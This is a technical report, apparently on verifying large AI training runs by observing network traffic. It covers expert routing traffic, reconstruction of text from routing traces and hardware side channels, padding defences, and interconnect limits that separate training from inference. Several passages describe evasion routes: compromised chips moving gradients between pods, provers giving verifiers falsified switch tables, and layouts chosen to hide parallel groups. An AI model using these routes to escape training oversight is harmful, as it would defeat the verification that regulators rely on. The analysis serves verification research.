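An observer learns more by measuring all-to-all traffic in finer detail. The total volume shows that a job uses a mixture-of-experts model and roughly how many copies of each token it sends. A traffic matrix recorded over time also shows which accelerators hold the busiest experts. A routing trace, which lists the experts chosen for each token at each layer, can be enough to reconstruct most of the text.

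### Routing, dispatch and combine

Each expert layer contains a router, a small part of the model that scores every expert for every token. Each token goes to the experts with the highest scores. In DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one additional shared expert processes every token.

Each expert layer has four all-to-alls. Two occur in the forward pass: dispatch sends tokens to their experts, and combine returns the results to each token's original accelerator, which adds them up. The other two are their counterparts in the backward pass.

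If accelerator A sends B ten tokens during dispatch, B returns ten results during combine. Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *MixNet* that the traffic matrices of all four exchanges are the same or transposed, with senders and receivers swapped. An observer who measures one can therefore infer the pattern of the other three.

### Bytes per token in DeepSeek-V3

The data sent per token in one exchange is

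copies sent × hidden size × bytes per number.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives all the values needed:

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Accelerators | 2,048 H800s, eight per server |
| Pipeline group | 16 |
| Expert group | 64 accelerators in eight servers |
| Layers | 61, of which 58 have experts |
| Hidden size | 7,168 |
| Routed experts | 256 per layer, four per accelerator |
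| Experts per token | 8 routed experts, on at most 4 servers |
| Number formats | 8 bits for dispatch, 16 bits for combine |
| Batch | 15,360 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens |

One copy of a token takes 7,168 bytes in the dispatch and 14,336 in the combine. Sending a separate copy to each of the eight experts would therefore take 172 kilobytes (KB) per layer in the forward pass.

DeepSeek's software sends less than this over the scale-out network, InfiniBand, because it sends each token only once to each server that holds any of that token's experts. The copy goes to the accelerator in the same position in that server as the sender is in its own, and the receiving accelerator forwards it over NVLink to the accelerators that need it. In the combine, the forwarding accelerator adds up the results from its server before returning them. DeepSeek also restricts the router to four servers per token,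 because an H800's NVLink connection is only about three times as fast as its network card.

If tokens spread evenly over the eight servers, one in eight of the chosen servers is the sender's own and needs no InfiniBand transfer. A token sent to four servers therefore needs an average of 3.5 InfiniBand copies, or 75 KB per layer in the forward pass. The backward pass uses similar formats and brings the total to 151 KB. Over 58 layers and 62.9 million tokens, each accelerator sends an average of 268 GB per step. Pipeline transfers would add only about 14 GB if they use 16-bit numbers.

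The 268 GB figure is calculated, not measured, and it leaves out the scaling factors that accompany 8-bit numbers. But measurements on other models also show that expert traffic can dominate. Liao and colleagues profiled two models that did not use tensor parallelism, and expert parallelism accounted for more than 80% of their traffic. A third model, Mixtral 8×7B, did use tensor parallelism, which accounted for 60% of its traffic, compared with 30% for expert parallelism.

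### Finding the limit on servers per token

The ratio of InfiniBand to NVLink traffic could reveal DeepSeek's limit of four servers per token. Sending a token to its eight experts takes about seven NVLink copies regardless of which servers hold them, because one time in eight the expert is on the accelerator where the token arrives and needs no NVLink copy. But the number of InfiniBand copies depends on how many servers hold the experts.

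The table gives the expected ratio for different limits. The lower figure in each range assumes that the router picks experts at random within the permitted servers, and the higher figure assumes that it always uses all of those servers.

| Most servers per token | InfiniBand copies | NVLink copies | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.75 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.54–2.63 | 7 | 0.36–0.38 |
| 4 (DeepSeek-V3) | 3.18–3.50 | 7 | 0.45–0.50 |
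| No limit | 4.63 | 7 | 0.66 |

Expert traffic is easier to isolate for DeepSeek-V3 than for many models. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because NVLink is slower on the H800 than on the H100. NVLink therefore carried little except expert traffic.

However, the ratio is roughly the number of servers per token divided by the number of experts per token, so a model that used two servers and four experts would also have a ratio of about 0.5. The observer can resolve the ambiguity by comparing the combine with the pipeline transfers. For each token, a pipeline transfer contains one vector of 16-bit numbers, and the combine at one layer contains 3.5 such vectors on InfiniBand and seven on NVLink. Multiplying both counts by 8/7 to allow for the copies that stay in place gives four servers and eight experts.

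To make this comparison, the observer must separate individual exchanges, which would be difficult because DeepSeek overlaps the exchanges of one micro-batch with the computation of another. From totals for a whole step, the observer can work out only the product of the number of copies and the number of expert layers per pipeline stage.

The software can also merge more copies than the observer expects. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia software that sends a token at most once to each accelerator, even if several of the token's experts are there. If the router chooses 16 experts per token and the experts are spread over eight accelerators, the software sends at most eight copies of each token instead of 16. The same method would raise each ratio in the table above by 0.03 to 0.05, enough to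 make an observer confuse a limit of four with a limit of five.

The ratio can also vary for a single model, because it depends on the communication software as much as on the model. When DeepSeek's online service generates text, for example, its software sends every copy directly over InfiniBand, without using NVLink.

### The traffic matrix over time

A matrix of expert traffic can count tokens instead of bytes, since every token sent is the same size. *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations* (2026) defines S_ij as the number of tokens that accelerator i sends to accelerator j. The sum of column j is the number of tokens that j receives, which shows how busy its experts are. Engineers track this number because the all-to-all cannot finish until the busiest accelerator has received all its tokens.

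Liao and colleagues recorded these matrices while training Mixtral 8×7B on 128 H800s. Heavy traffic ran between only a few pairs of accelerators, and the pairs changed from one step to the next. But expert traffic stayed within each pipeline stage, because experts in different stages do not exchange tokens directly. An observer could therefore use the matrix to find the boundaries between stages.

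*Ofan* (2026) recorded the routing at one layer of Qwen3-235B, which has 128 experts and routes each token to eight of them, and assigned one expert to each of 128 accelerators. Each accelerator sent an average of 492 megabytes (MB) over the scale-out network, while the busiest received 728 MB, or 1.48 times the average. The text was synthetic, so the imbalance could differ with real training data.

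The pattern depends on the model's input. *TopoEP* (2026) compared mathematics and computer code in a smaller Qwen3 model. In most layers, a few experts received several times an even share of the tokens, and the busiest experts changed between micro-batches. *ISER-MoE* (2026) tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, on five kinds of task and on random tokens, and found that most of the imbalance persists while the mix of text stays the same. A change in the long-run average pattern could therefore indicate a change in the data.

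The traffic pattern also changes during training. In Liao and colleagues' measurements, the experts' total loads became more equal as training progressed, although individual pairs of accelerators still exchanged very different amounts of data. *UltraEP* (2026) found very unstable loads in the first 25 batches of a run and a smoother average after 3,500. An observer might use this to distinguish the start of a run from a later stage, but neither paper tested that.

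Even coarse counts of the tokens sent to each expert can help identify the source of a model's input. Yang and Liu (2026) studied a genome model with 24 layers and eight experts per layer in *CipherGenome*. They encrypted the data sent to the experts, but whoever forwarded the messages could still count the tokens for each expert, in blocks of 256. Using these counts for 1,024 tokens of DNA, a classifier identified the correct source among 16 bacteria 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing.

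Longer requests made this easier because more text from one source gives a clearer average. In a test with 12 bacteria, accuracy was no better than chance at 256 tokens, but it reached 58.6% at 1,024 and 82.7% at 4,096. A training batch usually mixes many documents, so the counts would describe the mixture rather than any single document.

In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) averaged each expert's routing probability over a single text to help test whether a developer had fine-tuned the model on that text. Adding these averages to an existing test raised the detection rate by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, the test also needed the model's output probabilities for the text, which a network observer would not have.

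### What the matrix leaves out

An accelerator often holds several experts, and the matrix combines their tokens. In DeepSeek-V3's training run, the entry for one accelerator covers four experts per layer. Switch records are less detailed because a token first goes to the accelerator on the destination server that is in the same position as the sender. The records therefore identify only the destination server, which holds 32 experts per layer.

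An uneven traffic matrix can also have causes unrelated to experts. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) reports measurements of traffic between four servers answering questions with DeepSeek-V3, in which one server sent 2.13 times as much data as another. The software had split every expert across the accelerators instead of assigning whole experts to them, so the router's choices could not have caused the difference. The paper attributes it to an uneven load of tokens. An observer therefore has to find out how the job divides its experts before interpreting the matrix.

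### Reconstructing text from routing traces

A routing trace records which experts the router chose, but none of the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, tested whether software could recover the text from these choices alone. They used gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers. Each layer has 32 experts, four of which process each token.

They ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text, in sequences of 32, and recorded every choice. They then trained two decoders on the matching text and traces. One predicted each token from its own trace and recovered 63.1% of tokens. The other used the traces of all 32 tokens in a sequence together and recovered 91.2% of tokens in a separate set of 10 million.

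The second decoder did better because neighbouring words make each other easier to guess. The correct answer was among its ten best guesses 94.8% of the time, so most of its remaining errors were not near misses.

Nuriyev and Kulp also estimated how much information a trace could contain. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so the choice at each layer carries at most 15.1 bits. Over 24 layers, this gives an upper bound of 363 bits per token. The estimate falls to 206 bits after accounting for the model using some combinations more often than others. This is still too high, because the choice at one layer helps predict the choice at another.

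By comparison, specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits. The trace can hold far more information than that, which helps explain why an imperfect trace can still reveal text. When Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the recorded experts with random ones, accuracy fell as the share of replacements rose, but they could still reconstruct some of the text.

For a private training run, the decoder would need examples of text paired with traces from the same model or a closely related one. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test whether a decoder works on a different model. A router also keeps changing during training, so a decoder trained on an early version might fail on a later one. They used routing choices from all 24 layers and did not measure accuracy with fewer. Still, they recommend protecting routing traces as carefully as the text itself, and a verifier who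 collected traces would need to do the same.

### Routing leaks through hardware

An observer may not need access to the router to learn these choices. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) inferred them while a computer ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model that chooses six of 64 experts. Their measuring program ran on the same machine and used signals such as the GPU's performance counters and delays in memory access.

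In the experiments, the model processes all the tokens in a prompt together, so an observer of the hardware can learn only how many went to each expert. When the model writes an answer, it processes one token at a time, so the observer can learn which experts processed each token.

The counts were enough to infer medical details, such as a patient's illness, with 99.8% success when the prompts followed a known template. When the prompts were free-form, Ding and colleagues identified the illness in only 56.5% of short prompts and 68.8% of long ones, even with exact counts taken directly from the model.

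The reconstruction recovered 92.8% of the tokens in the answers when the model ran on a CPU and 82.5% when it ran on a GPU. Other programs running at the same time made the measurements less reliable, and three of them reduced the share of chosen experts that the GPU method identified from 94.3% to 68.3%.

These experiments show that expert choices can leak from a machine whose software never reports them. However, the observer had to run a program on that machine, and the experiments did not measure network traffic.

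### From byte counts to a routing trace

Traffic between accelerators combines the expert choices of many tokens, which loses most of the information about those choices. Suppose an observer knew exactly how many tokens went to each expert at every layer of gpt-oss-20b. With 4,096 tokens in the batch, each count has 4,097 possible values, or about 12 bits. The model has 32 × 24 = 768 counts, so together they hold at most about 9,216 bits, or 2.25 bits per token. Real counts contain less information because they stay fairly close to their averages.

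The same calculation for smaller batches gives:

| Tokens in the batch | Most information in the counts |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 363 bits per token, since the counts are the routing trace |
| 32 | 121 bits per token |
| 256 | 24 bits per token |
| 4,096 | 2.25 bits per token |

At 4,096 tokens, the counts hold far less information per token than the 17.6 bits needed to specify a token on its own. They could still reveal the subject of the text, as in the genome experiment. At 32 or 256 tokens, the limit is above 17.6 bits, but reconstruction might still fail because an observer would have to work out which choices belonged to the same token.

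Training uses batches at the large end of this range. In Liao and colleagues' Mixtral run, each micro-batch had eight sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 32,768 tokens in total. Text generation uses much smaller batches. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives an example with about 32 tokens per accelerator, and Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a newer DeepSeek service with 256. The per-accelerator numbers matter here because a traffic matrix separates the counts by sender.

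Traffic is easier to interpret when each accelerator holds only one expert. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes text generation on 320 accelerators, with one expert on each and direct transfers over InfiniBand. A transfer from accelerator A to accelerator B then means that a token on A went to B's expert, whereas if B held several experts, the transfer alone wouldn't show which one received the token. If the software sent each token as a separate message in a predictable order, an observer with packet timings might recover something close to a routing trace. Nobody appears to have tested this on a real network.

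### Padding the messages

Developers could hide the counts by making every message the same size. Fixed-size buffers alone don't guarantee this. The Nvidia software, for instance, reserves space for the largest possible number of tokens from each sender but does not transmit activations for the empty slots. It would have to send dummy data in those slots to hide the counts.

The overhead depends on how much the developer wants to hide. In the *Ofan* example, padding every accelerator's incoming traffic to 728 MB, the amount the busiest one receives, would increase total traffic by 48%. The duration might increase by less, since the exchange already has to wait for the busiest accelerator. But the observer would still learn the largest load at each layer, which changes with the text.

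Yang and Liu measured the same compromise in their genome model. Padding every expert in a layer to that layer's largest count took 1.38 times as many slots and cut the classifier's accuracy from 54.9% to 8.9%, close to chance. Padding protected longer requests less well, cutting accuracy from 78.8% to 23.3% at 4,096 tokens. Making the counts independent of the text removed the leak but took 2.71 times as many slots at 1,024 tokens.

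Complete padding would add much more overhead in DeepSeek-V3's training run. Each token would have to go to all 64 accelerators in its expert group, which would double its InfiniBand copies from 3.5 to seven and increase its NVLink copies from seven to 56. At the speeds in the technical report, NVLink would become the bottleneck and the exchange would take about five times as long. The developer could save bandwidth with a smaller fixed size, but tokens that did not fit would have to wait or go without their chosen expert. DeepSeek reports that it dropped no tokens during training.

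### Balancing the experts

Developers already try to even out the load for speed, which makes the matrix less informative. DeepSeek-V3's training software adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score. At the end of each step, it lowers the bias of experts that received too many tokens and raises the bias of those that received too few. The bias affects only which experts the router chooses, not how much weight their results get. An older method adds a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse.

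Balancing also reduces the amount of padding needed. When *Ofan* gave each accelerator a second expert slot and used the extra slots for copies of popular experts, the busiest accelerator's load fell from 1.48 to 1.13 times the average. Padding the others to match it would then add 13% to the total load. However, each accelerator has to store two experts instead of one. *UltraEP* also warns that placing copies according to past loads can make the imbalance worse when the text changes quickly.

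*Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (2026) puts the heaviest load in ordinary training at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the average. It explains that relative differences in load between experts shrink with the square root of the number of tokens each receives, so four times as many tokens would halve them. The paper's benchmarks forced the load to be exactly even by assigning tokens to experts at random. Real training never does this, because the router's choices would have no effect.

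DeepSeek's bias adjustment balances load across whole batches, so an individual text can still use some experts far more than others. DeepSeek added only a very small penalty for imbalance within a sequence, to prevent extreme cases. Balancing therefore hides much less from an observer who can isolate a few hundred tokens than from one who sees only the total for a step, and it does nothing to protect a routing trace.

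## How newer network designs change what can be seen

LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter assume that each server holds about eight accelerators, that tensor-parallel traffic stays inside the server, and that all other traffic crosses ordinary packet switches. Four newer designs each break at least one of these assumptions: NVLink that spans a whole rack, switches that add up gradients in transit, networks that spread each transfer over many paths, and optical switches that reconnect links during a job. These designs mostly change which device the configuration can be observed from, and that device may have a different owner.

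The table shows what scale-out switches would record about the 64-accelerator job under each design, assuming ring all-reduces except where the switches do the adding. The papers that propose these designs include no tests of what an observer could infer, so the entries are based on how each design works.

| Design | What the scale-out switches record | Where to find the groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
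| Servers of eight, ordinary switches | 32 pipeline pairs and 64 data-parallel pairs | Flow records |
| One rack of 72 | Nothing | Inside the rack, on NVLink |
| Reduction inside switches | 32 pipeline pairs, and 64 accelerators each exchanging data with a switch | Switch tables and the network's central manager |
| Packet spreading | The same 96 pairs, possibly in fragments | Flow records, combined if necessary |
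| Optical circuits | No packets, only which ports are connected | Circuit settings |

### Rack-scale NVLink

Nvidia's current rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, connects 72 accelerators with NVLink. It holds 18 servers with four accelerators each, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* that such racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle by July 2026. Meta plans to connect its Vera Rubin systems with Nvidia's Spectrum-6 Ethernet switches (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*).

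Developers have a strong reason to keep traffic inside the rack, where each accelerator has far more bandwidth. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for each Rubin accelerator of 1,800 gigabytes per second of scale-up bandwidth (within the rack) and 100 of scale-out bandwidth (between racks).

The 64-accelerator job fits in one rack, so none of its training traffic would reach a scale-out switch. LLMPrism would find no job, and SkeletonHunter would have no bursts to compare. An outside verifier who relied on scale-out records could therefore miss any job of up to 72 accelerators. Baker and colleagues define large-scale training as using thousands of chips, far more than 72, but racks are becoming more powerful even when they hold the same number of accelerators. By Madhavan and colleagues' figures, a Rubin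 accelerator is almost four times as fast as a B200 in 8-bit arithmetic, and both come in racks of 72.

Larger jobs still have to cross between racks. Suppose Meta had trained Llama 3 405B on 256 racks, using 64 accelerators in each. What a scale-out observer could infer would depend on which groups shared a rack:

| Contents of each rack | Inferred copies | Inferred accelerators per copy | Inferred parameters per accelerator | Inferred model size |
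| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight pipeline stages of one copy | 128 (correct) | 128 (correct) | 3.19 billion | 408 billion |
| One pipeline stage of eight copies | 16 | 1,024 | 0.42 billion | About 430 billion |

In the upper row, all the data-parallel traffic crosses between racks, so the estimate of model size works as before. But the observer can't see most of the pipeline traffic, and so would infer two pipeline stages instead of 16.

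In the lower row, eight members of each data group share a rack, and the observer sees them as one. The estimated model size is still only about 6% too high because two errors nearly cancel. The observer counts only an eighth of the copies, but each network card also carries about an eighth of the gradient traffic. This assumes that the software spreads the traffic between racks evenly over the cards.

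Newer network designs can hide more of the traffic from mixture-of-experts models than from dense ones. A single rack could hold one of DeepSeek-V3's 64-accelerator expert groups, which would move each accelerator's 268 GB of expert traffic per step off InfiniBand. The InfiniBand switches would then carry only the 14 GB of pipeline traffic and the gradient exchange, and an observer could mistake the model for a dense one.

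This information can now be read only from the NVLink hardware, and whoever administers the rack controls the readings. The readings are also harder to interpret, because an accelerator's NVLink total may now include pipeline, expert and data-parallel traffic as well as tensor-parallel traffic. An observer would need readings taken within each step to separate them.

Scale-up networks could eventually grow beyond 72 accelerators. Madhavan and colleagues explain that passive copper cables carry signals only about a metre at current speeds, which limits the network to one rack of roughly 72 to 144 GPUs. They simulated optical links joining up to 1,152 GPUs, but only for running trained models. Nvidia's planned Kyber rack would connect 144 GPUs, according to 龙 in the Chinese news article *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that Kyber had slipped to 2028, James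 (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. Nvidia denied the delay, according to Li (2026) in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*.

### Reduction inside switches

In some networks, the switches rather than the accelerators add up the gradients in an all-reduce. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) explains how Nvidia's SHARP does this on InfiniBand, where the switches intercept the all-reduce packets, do the arithmetic and send back the result.

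*EPIC* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for doing the same on Ethernet. Each accelerator sends its gradients to a nearby switch, which adds up the matching packets from the group's members. If the group spans several switches, the switches form a tree and pass partial sums up to its root. They then send copies of the total back down to every member.

Members of a data-parallel group no longer send gradients to one another, so the 64 data-parallel pairs in the example no longer appear in the flow records. The pipeline pairs still appear, because point-to-point transfers involve no summing.

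LLMPrism would then report four jobs of 16 accelerators, one for each copy of the model, because the pipeline pairs link the servers only in twos. A verifier checking a limit on job size could mistake one large job for several small ones. If the program treated the switch as another endpoint, it would reconnect the four copies but also merge them with any other job whose gradients the same switch adds up.

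SkeletonHunter should be less affected because it doesn't use destinations. The network cards would still send a burst at the end of each step, but it would be smaller because each accelerator sends its gradients once, whatever the group's size n, instead of 2(n − 1)/n times. In the example, each accelerator would send 4.9 GB instead of 7.3 GB.

The change lets an observer work out the number of parameters per accelerator without knowing the size of the data group. But an observer who wrongly assumed a ring of four accelerators would divide by 1.5 and underestimate the model's size by a third.

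When switches add up packets, group membership has to be stored in the switches so that they combine the right ones. In EPIC, each switch has a lookup table with the network addresses of the endpoints it serves. A central manager calculates a tree for each group when the job sets up the group, and has the switches delete their entries when the group ends. Before each collective operation, the accelerators send a short message giving the operation's type, its root and the amount of data.

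A cloud provider that ran such a network wouldn't need to infer the data groups, because they would be in its own tables. A customer couldn't withhold or falsify the membership without corrupting its own gradients. The provider would still have to work out which kind of parallelism each group served, but the announced sizes and the timing would make that fairly easy.

An outside verifier would have to read the tables while the job was running, or rely on a log. A prover that ran the switches could hand over a false copy. The verifier could also overcount groups, because one version of EPIC sets up 2N + 1 separate groups for N members to handle different operations. The 16 data groups in the example would appear as 144, so the verifier should count distinct sets of members.

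The flow records could also change during a job. When a switch lacks memory for a group, EPIC can fall back on ordinary software such as NCCL, and the pairs missing from the records would reappear. EPIC doesn't cover the all-to-all exchanges of mixture-of-experts models, so these remain visible as traffic between accelerators.

Yuan and colleagues' main hardware tests used eight GPUs in four servers on one switch. Their design trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model 31.3% faster than NCCL with only tensor parallelism, but 1.2% faster with only data parallelism. The gain is therefore largest for tensor groups that extend beyond one server, which rack-scale NVLink makes less common.

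### Packets spread over many paths

The networks that Krebs and colleagues studied spread the packets of each flow over all the spine switches, whereas older data-centre networks usually keep them on one path.

Spreading a transfer's packets across several paths might not change what can be seen in the 64-accelerator example, because the eight accelerators on a rail can share one switch. Even in a larger network, the switch next to the sender handles the whole transfer before the packets separate.

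An observer at a single spine switch would see only part of each transfer. Suppose a pipeline transfer of 33.6 MB crosses a network with 16 spine switches. If each packet carries 4,096 bytes of data, the transfer consists of 8,192 packets, and each switch would handle about 512. If the network chose paths at random, the count at each switch would typically vary by about 22 packets, or 4%, from one transfer to the next.

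This variation is enough to make LLMPrism's labelling rule fail. At a single spine switch, pipeline transfers would have many slightly different sizes, so the program would label the pair data-parallel. Allowing a tolerance of several per cent would help, as would adding up the fragments from all 16 switches.

A single spine switch, however, becomes more useful for estimating which accelerators communicate with each other. When each flow stays on one path, the switch carries all of some transfers and none of others. When traffic is spread evenly, it carries a sixteenth of nearly every transfer that crosses the spine, so an observer could estimate the traffic matrix for those transfers by multiplying the switch's counts by 16.

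Traffic can also split before it reaches the first switch. Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, note that NCCL may send the parallel channels of one collective operation through several network cards. Some cards can also divide their capacity among up to four ports. If those ports lead to different switches, no single switch has a complete record.

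Spreading traffic therefore divides the information among switches, usually all run by the same operator. The operator can recombine it, but a verifier with access to only some of the switches may not be able to.

### Optical circuit switching

An optical circuit switch directs light from one fibre to another without reading the packets, so it can't produce flow records or count bytes. It uses much less power than a packet switch, but each port connects to only one other port at a time, while an accelerator in a large job needs to reach several others.

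*Photonic Rails in ML Datacenters* (Ding, Ouyang and Singh, 2025) proposes changing the connections during each training step. The design replaces the packet switches on each rail with optical ones and relies on a job rarely using all its groups at once. For instance, the switch connects the members of the data groups while they combine gradients, then reconnects the same ports for pipeline transfers. It changes the circuits only when the kind of parallelism changes.

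The gaps between kinds of traffic are usually long enough to do this. When Ding and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, more than 75% of the gaps lasted over a millisecond. For Llama 3.1 405B on about 1,000 H100s, they calculate 127 gaps in a step of roughly 20 seconds. Their formula for the number of gaps depends on the numbers of pipeline stages, layers and micro-batches, so the count gives some information about all three.

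*Opus* (Ding and Kataria, 2026) describes the software that controls the switches. A component on each accelerator records the groups and operations during the first few steps so it can request each new set of circuits in advance. A controller for the whole job collects these requests and passes them to a program that manages the switches on each rail.

The requests reveal much of the configuration directly. Each contains a number with one digit per pipeline stage, where 0 stands for pipeline traffic and the other digits stand for other kinds of parallelism. In the paper's three-stage example, 111 means that all three stages are combining gradients. The number changes to 001 when the first two stages start exchanging activations.

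For the 64-accelerator job, the number would have two digits. When it was 11, the switch on each rail would connect its eight accelerators in two rings of four, and when it was 00, the switch would connect them in four pairs. Without analyzing transfer sizes or frequencies, anyone with the switch settings could tell that data parallelism is 4 and pipeline parallelism is 2, which leaves a tensor-parallel size of 8. The times when the settings change would also reveal the length of a step.

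Opus handles the all-to-all exchanges of mixture-of-experts models by arranging the accelerators in a different ring order on each rail, so that most pairs have a short route on at least one rail. Different ring orders across rails would therefore suggest expert parallelism. The traffic over those rings wouldn't show how many tokens went to each expert, because accelerators also forward data for one another.

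With optical switching, the switch operator can no longer measure traffic volume. How long a circuit stays open gives only an upper limit on the volume. For instance, a circuit that stayed open for a second could have carried 50 GB, even if the accelerator sent only the example's 7.3 GB of data-parallel traffic. To estimate the size of the model, an observer would need the counters on the network cards or a tap on the fibre.

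With optical switches, a cloud provider no longer has to infer which accelerators form a group, as it does with packet switches, but it loses easy access to traffic volumes. A customer would have difficulty keeping the groups private, because data can't reach an accelerator without a circuit.

In-job switching is still a research prototype. Ding and Kataria tested it on eight GPUs in four servers, with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism all set to 2, and the circuits changed four times per training step. After each change, the network cards took about six seconds to report a working connection. Turning off automatic negotiation of link settings reduced this to about three seconds. Ding and Kataria attribute the delay to the cards' firmware. They estimate that training steps would take less than 6.7% longer, assuming that a change takes at most 100 milliseconds.

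Google already uses optical switches in its clusters of TPUs, its own accelerators, but sets the circuits before a job starts, according to Ding and colleagues. An operator could tell from fixed circuits which accelerators could work together, but not when the job moved from one kind of parallelism to another. Opus can also fall back after failures to a single fixed ring through all of the job's accelerators. A customer could choose such a ring to hide the groups, but communication would be slower and the operator could still count the accelerators in the ring.

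## Telling training from inference by bytes between servers: the 2026 interconnect-limit experiment

A verifier who only needs to rule out large-scale training may not have to work out a job's configuration. Under an interconnect limit, accelerators in a small group exchange data at full speed, but traffic between groups is capped. Inference, or running a trained model to answer requests, should still work, because each group can hold a complete copy of the model and exchange only requests and answers with the outside. Large-scale training should become impractically slow, because copies of the model in different groups have to combine their gradients.

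Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested whether the number of bytes sent between servers can distinguish training from inference, using two servers with two accelerators each. They measured about 100,000 times as much traffic between the servers during training as during text generation.

### From fixed sets to switchable links

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to a January 2024 RAND working paper on technical ways to exempt some AI chips from US export controls. In it, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", a small number of chips with fast links to one another and little bandwidth to anything else.

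*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a design in which each chip would exchange data only with chips authorised for the same set, or pod. The chips would test for unauthorised changes and stop working if they found any. Repairs would be awkward, because chips in large clusters fail fairly often and the pod would need a secure way to accept a replacement. The paper also describes an alternative in which a regulator could raise or lower the number of chips each chip may communicate with. Under either design, a few compromised devices could carry gradients between pods, so an evader might not have to tamper with every chip.

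*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes moving the restriction from the chip to the network, so that operators could apply it to chips they already own. A physical switch in the networking equipment would have a fast setting, such as 400 gigabits per second, and a slow one of perhaps 1 megabit per second. Inspections and security cameras would show which setting was in use. The verifier would not need the prover's code, data or model parameters. However, a government that left the agreement could quickly restore the fast links.

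### Estimating the gap

Scher and Thiergart based their proposed limit on Llama 3.1 405B. They used pods of 128 accelerators because each copy of the model occupied that many during training. In every training step, a pod has to send one gradient per parameter and receive the combined result. During inference, it only has to exchange tokens, which take about two bytes each without compression.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin made a similar estimate for the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 and a group of 72 accelerators. They put training traffic at roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second and inference traffic at 10⁶. The table reworks both estimates for traffic in one direction.

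| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators per group | 128 | 72 |
| Gradients, at two bytes each | 0.81 TB | 1.34 TB |
| Length of a training step | 6.2 seconds | 10 seconds (assumed) |
| Training traffic | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Inference tokens per accelerator | About 310 per second | 10,000 per second |
| Inference traffic | 85 KB/s | 1.4 MB/s |
| Training traffic divided by inference traffic | 1.5 million | 93,000 |

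Meta's real training run moved about three times as much data as the first column suggests, because of its 32-bit gradients and sharding.

The training figures in the two columns are almost equal, so nearly all of the difference in the ratio comes from inference. The later estimate assumes that each accelerator processes 32 times as many tokens. As inference gets faster, its traffic grows, which narrows the range in which a limit can be set.

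To choose a limit, Scher and Thiergart first allowed for training methods that might need 10,000 times less communication, which reduced the training requirement from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. They wanted to make even such training about 100 times slower, so they suggested a limit of 1 megabit per second, or 125 KB/s. That limit is only about one and a half times the traffic they estimated for Llama inference.

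The DeepSeek-R1 group in the second column would need more than ten times that limit, and more than the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used in their test. Their figure of 10,000 tokens per second is an upper estimate. Scher and Thiergart expect that software could compress tokens to less than one bit each, which would reduce the group's traffic to under 90 KB/s.

Developers could also try to divide a model's layers among groups, so that activations cross the boundary instead of gradients for the whole model. This narrows the gap. In Llama, one token's activations and their gradients take about 31,000 times as many bits as the token itself, compared with 1.5 million times as many for data parallelism. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which 128 pods form one long pipeline, which could process 12.5 tokens per second at 125 KB/s. Even if compression and other savings improved this a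 hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

### Fitting a served model inside a group

These estimates assume that a complete copy of the model fits inside one group during inference. Some services use larger layouts, such as DeepSeek-V3's 320 accelerators for text generation.

With the number formats from DeepSeek-V3's training run, the expert traffic would be about 10 MB per token across all layers. If the operator had to divide the 320 accelerators into groups of 72, most of this traffic would cross between groups, and even one token per second would exceed a limit of 1 MB/s. The operator would have to fit the model into one group, perhaps less efficiently, or negotiate a larger group.

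A larger group makes it easier to train inside the boundary, where the limit has no effect. One group could do only a modest amount of training by current standards. At the same speed per GPU as Meta's run, 128 H100s would need about 19 years to do what 16,384 did in 54 days. Faster accelerators shorten that time, so the permitted group size might have to fall as hardware improves, even as operators ask for bigger groups to handle larger models.

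### The test on two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two Microsoft Azure servers, each with two Nvidia A100 accelerators. A 100-gigabit Ethernet link joined the servers. This version of the server had no NVLink, so the accelerators inside each one exchanged data over PCIe, the ordinary connection between a computer's processor and its expansion cards.

A small program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the values to a database. Most of the published figures are averages over five minutes, or about 20 readings. Individual all-reduces finish in milliseconds, so these averages can't show them, and training appears as a nearly flat line.

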